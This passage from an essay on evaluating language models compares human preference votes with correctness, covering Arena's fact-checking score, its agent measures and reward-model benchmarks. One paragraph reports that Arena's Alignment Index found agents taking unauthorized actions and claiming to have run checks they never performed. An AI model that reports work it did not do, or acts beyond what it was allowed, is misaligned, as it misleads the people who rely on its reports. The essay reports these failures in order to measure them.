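Ten practitioners tried the interface, and their choices show how much depends on who sets the priorities. One participant, who was choosing a model for teaching mathematics, saw that a MiniMax model did poorly at comparing decimal numbers and gave this little weight because students could probably make such comparisons themselves. But a model that misjudges which of two decimals is larger could mark a student's correct answer wrong. Jung and colleagues warn that users may set weights that reflect narrow aims or an incomplete understanding of the task.

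Some requests have no correct answer but are not simply matters of taste. Jung and colleagues looked at political and historical disputes in which one model took a side and the other presented several views. The one-sided answer won 54% of 81 decided votes, with a 95% interval of 44% to 65%, which is consistent with an even split. An even split could mean that voters didn't care or that they held opposing convictions. For such requests, an evaluator would do better to report how different groups of voters divided than to name a winner.

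### Giving voters the reference answer

An alternative to separate grading is to show voters the correct answer and tell them to put correctness first. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* to check the automatic scoring of their benchmark, which tests whether misleading hints make models abandon correct answers. Annotators saw the question, the reference answer and two anonymous responses. They could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses were otherwise tied. They could also answer "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge".

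Across 1,500 comparisons, the annotators agreed with the automatic scores 94.9% of the time. Agreement was 97% to 100% when they compared two responses to one version of a question, and 88% when they weighed responses to several versions at once.

On the 250 comparisons without a hint, the annotators agreed with the automatic scorer 98.4% of the time. The scorer gives a tie whenever both answers are right or both are wrong, so the annotators must rarely have used style to pick a winner, although the rules allowed it. Arena's voters, by contrast, picked a winner in 56% of mathematics pairs with two correct answers. The instructions and the visible reference answer probably explain much of this difference, but the responses may also have differed less in style than Arena's. The test was also small, with 25 questions for each type of comparison and one annotator per pair.

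Showing voters a reference answer largely solves the problem of missed errors. But if they then vote almost exactly as an automatic matcher would, their votes cost more and add little beyond a check on the matcher, which is what Sun and colleagues wanted.

If people do use style to break ties, their votes can still hide a difference in accuracy, and the ranking can depend on how often they call a tie. In the 100-task example, suppose voters always choose the correct answer in a discriminative pair, call the ten pairs of wrong answers ties, and prefer B in 60% of the pairs with two correct answers. Counting a tie as half a win, B gets 10 + 36 + 5 = 51 wins and still ranks first. If the same voters call half of the pairs with two correct answers ties, A gets 52 wins and ranks first.

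### Letting voters run the code

Voters get some of the same help without a reference answer when they can see both programs run before voting, as on BigCodeArena. In July 2026, Arena extended its own coding votes to full-stack applications, which have a server and stored data behind the visible page (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Faults in these applications are harder to see, because a shop's checkout page may work perfectly while the program behind it saves the wrong price.

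Software can do some of the testing. Arena (2026) had AI agents use applications before judging them, and reports that training a model with these verdicts as the only reward raised the model's score by 50 Arena points. Because Arena points come from votes, the gain shows that using an application helps a judge predict what people like. It doesn't measure how often the applications did what the user had asked.

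If a programming request specifies exactly what the program must do, an evaluator can run tests first and let people try and vote on only the programs that pass. The votes then measure how pleasant a working program is to use.

### Arena's fact-checking score

In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with automatic fact-checking. Arena samples contests at random and extracts every claim that can be checked on the web. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

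By the launch, Arena had checked more than 2 million claims. In contests without web search, 76% had a checkable claim in at least one answer, the average answer contained five claims, and 87% of the claims were true.

Arena needs a special rule for answers that make no checkable claims, because a model could otherwise gain or lose by saying nothing. If only one answer makes checkable claims, Arena records a factual tie when those claims are true overall and a loss for that answer when they are false. A model that always declined to answer would therefore never lose a factual comparison, so Arena relies on the votes to lower its ranking.

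Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' factuality and preference scores. As factuality counted for more, most of the models that voters liked best fell. OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level.

This seems to conflict with Remeli and Hardt's experiments, in which paired comparisons ranked models in almost the same order as accuracy did, but the two measured different things. Remeli and Hardt graded the answer to the question, while Arena averages over every checkable claim a model makes. An answer that makes nine true background claims but gets wrong the one fact the user asked for scores 90%. Arena also used people's votes, whereas Remeli and Hardt used language models told to look for correctness.

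The fact-checking score is also of little use for calculations. Nobody can look up the price of the jacket after two discounts, so the $52 answer may contain no claim that can be checked that way. A reference answer or a calculator would show whether $52 is correct.

### Arena's measures for agents

Arena also ranks agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or web search, and it does so without paired votes. Arena assigns models to users' sessions at random and estimates how much each one improves the results compared with the average. At its launch in June 2026, the ranking averaged five measures:

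| Measure | What counts in a model's favor |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user presses the approval button |
| Praise and complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaint |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's fix after a correction |
| Recovery from command-line errors | The agent soon issues a command that works |
| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist |

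None of these measures directly checks the final answer, though some of their names suggest otherwise. "Confirmed success" means that a user approved the result, and users can approve a wrong one, as the students did with faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Calling a nonexistent tool is an objective error, but an agent can use only real tools and still return the wrong total. The first three measures are closer to preference, and the last two to reliability.

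Arena has since corrected two of the measures. Steerability had measured only what happened after a user corrected the model. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would have scored 90%, while a model that made one mistake and failed to fix it would have scored zero. Since September 30, the measure has also given credit for turns that needed no correction. On October 12, Arena replaced recovery from command-line errors with the number of errors per command, for the same reason. Arena now uses a language model to identify errors, because the earlier rules had sometimes flagged commands that worked. Arena updated its definitions again on November 18.

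The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on October 8, comes closer to checking what agents say about their work. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it measures unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions, and the failures included claims about checks that the agents never performed. The index can reveal that an agent did not run the tests it reported, but the agent's program may still be correct.

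Arena took the opposite approach in July 2026 when it launched AutoEvals, which ranks models using reward models trained on Arena users' preferences. This is cheaper than collecting new votes, but the rankings predict preference and reproduce any errors that voters make consistently.

### Testing reward models on both signals

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that scores reward models separately on how well they predict human preference and correctness. If the two were nearly the same, a reward model that predicted one well would also predict the other well.

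The preference part has 16,038 pairs of answers from Arena, with the human vote on each. The correctness part has 2,555 requests from five automatically graded tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, code and following instructions. Each request comes with 32 answers from a single model, for a total of 81,760 answers. Frick and colleagues generally left out requests on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, because these give a reward model little to choose between.

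Reward models had difficulty telling a right answer from a wrong one by the same model. The best, Athene-RM-70B, preferred the correct answer in 69% of pairs on average, with a high of 79% in mathematics and a low of 59% in graduate-level science. A baseline that appears to judge answers only by their length scored 46% on average and 31% on code.

The researchers then tested which scores predict the results of training. They used each of nine reward models to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 8,000 requests, the reward model scored 16 answers, and training made the highest-scoring answer more likely than a lower-scoring one. Arena users compared the trained models with one another and with three untrained ones, casting 12,190 votes in September 2024. The nine trained models scored between 1,172 and 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original model. Four scored slightly below the original,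 though within the margin of error.

The best predictor of these scores was how often a reward model agreed with individual human votes. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average. Correctness was a weaker predictor, and mathematics was the most useful of the five tests. The correlation between average accuracy on the correctness pairs and the final Arena score, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.60.

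Both figures are imprecise because they come from only nine reward models. The 95% interval is about 0.3 to 0.96 for the first and −0.1 to 0.9 for the second. Frick and colleagues also compared many possible measures on the same nine results, which tends to make the best measure look better than it is.

The test's design also favored preference over correctness, because the outcome was measured by Arena votes. The test shows that agreement with voters helps a developer train a model that voters like. Nobody measured whether the nine trained models had become more accurate, so we don't know which score would have predicted gains in accuracy. When the researchers applied style control to the outcome, the correlations with preference fell slightly and those with correctness did not change.

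The training results were almost uncorrelated with how well a reward model ranked the 20 models in the preference data. Landesberg found a similar gap when using judges to select answers.

### Preferences with the errors removed

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team and its partners, removes errors from the comparison. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The researchers first filtered out texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair was included only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

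Four standard reward models, which read an answer and output a single number, chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. General-purpose language models used as judges chose it 53.9% of the time. The best result, 81.8% on the English pairs, came from a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing, but other models of that type scored as low as 50.3%.

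One standard model scored above the average, reaching 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, which is far too high to be chance. Two others have the same English average and identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error in the results. Leaving out those two rows raises the average to 54.7%, which is still poor.

*Beyond Correctness* concludes that current reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors. The low scores fit that explanation, but they could also mean that the models are poor judges in general. Two of the four models, both from Skywork, also appear in the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, where they preferred the correct answer in only 61% and 56% of pairs. They were also weak at detecting errors, at least when the same model wrote both answers.

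Poems and stories also differ greatly from worked solutions. The benchmark shows that a reward model's success on tests with obvious errors is a poor predictor of how well it judges writing. Testing whether it can recognize the better of two correct explanations would require the same kind of benchmark, built from correct answers to deterministic tasks.

### Partly checkable requests and useful wrong answers

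Many requests combine a part that can be checked with one that has no single right answer. A user might ask for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, with an explanation for a beginner. When comparing two responses, an evaluator can test both functions and ask people to compare the explanations only if both pass. It helps to write down in advance which parts of a request will be checked for correctness, because people are otherwise tempted to treat a fault as minor when they like the rest of the answer.

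Long factual answers are harder to grade because they can be mostly right. Arena's answers average five claims each, and 87% of the claims are true. If errors were independent, only about half of the answers would be free of false claims, and with ten claims per answer, only about a quarter would be. The real shares should be higher because errors probably cluster in some answers. Requiring every claim to be true favors short answers, while averaging can give a high score to an answer that has a serious error but many trivial true claims. Grading the claims that answer the user's question separately from the background avoids both problems, but someone has to decide which claims answer the question.

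The combined procedure also ignores differences between wrong answers, even though some wrong answers are still useful. Evaluators could tell voters that both answers are wrong, show them the right one, and ask which would be easier to fix. Without the warning, voters might prefer the answer whose mistake is harder to notice. Evaluators should report these votes separately too.

### When a single ranking is required

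A buyer with two results can weigh them as the job requires, but a leaderboard with one column needs a fixed rule. Arena fits one set of scores to both votes and factual comparisons by minimizing

total error = (1 − w) × error on votes + w × error on factual comparisons

Here w is the weight on factuality, which Arena sets at 25%. With only two models, the result is a weighted average of their shares of wins.

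This rule still ranks B first in the 100-task example when correctness replaces factuality. If the tasks that only one model solves count as wins and the rest as ties, A scores 55% on correctness and B scores 45%. B's combined share is 0.75 × 54.6% + 0.25 × 45%, or 52.2%. A moves ahead only if correctness has a weight above about 48%. The weight needed to change the order would differ on Arena's leaderboard, because Arena scales its factual comparisons to vary as much as votes do.

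The weight is easier to choose if it stands for something concrete to a buyer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, and when both answers are correct, the preferred one earns v extra points. A then scores 80 + 24v and B scores 70 + 36v. B scores higher only if v is above 0.83, so a better explanation would have to be worth almost as much as a correct answer. If each wrong answer also subtracts a point, v has to exceed 1.67.

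Another rule is to require a minimum accuracy and rank the models that reach it by preference. This suits a buyer who knows how many errors the business can tolerate. But the cutoff can change which model ranks first. At 75% only A qualifies, while at 65% both do and B ranks first. A model whose accuracy is close to the cutoff may pass or fail by chance.

*How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defends the 25% weight by saying that Arena's fact-checking is pedantic. It argues that most people would prefer a long, helpful answer that is 90% true to a very short one with no errors, unless the stakes are extremely high. That is reasonable for a travel guide but not for a calculation, because a customer who receives the wrong total gains nothing from the true statements around it. Arena's method would allow a different weight for each purpose, but users could not change the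 weight when the ranking launched.
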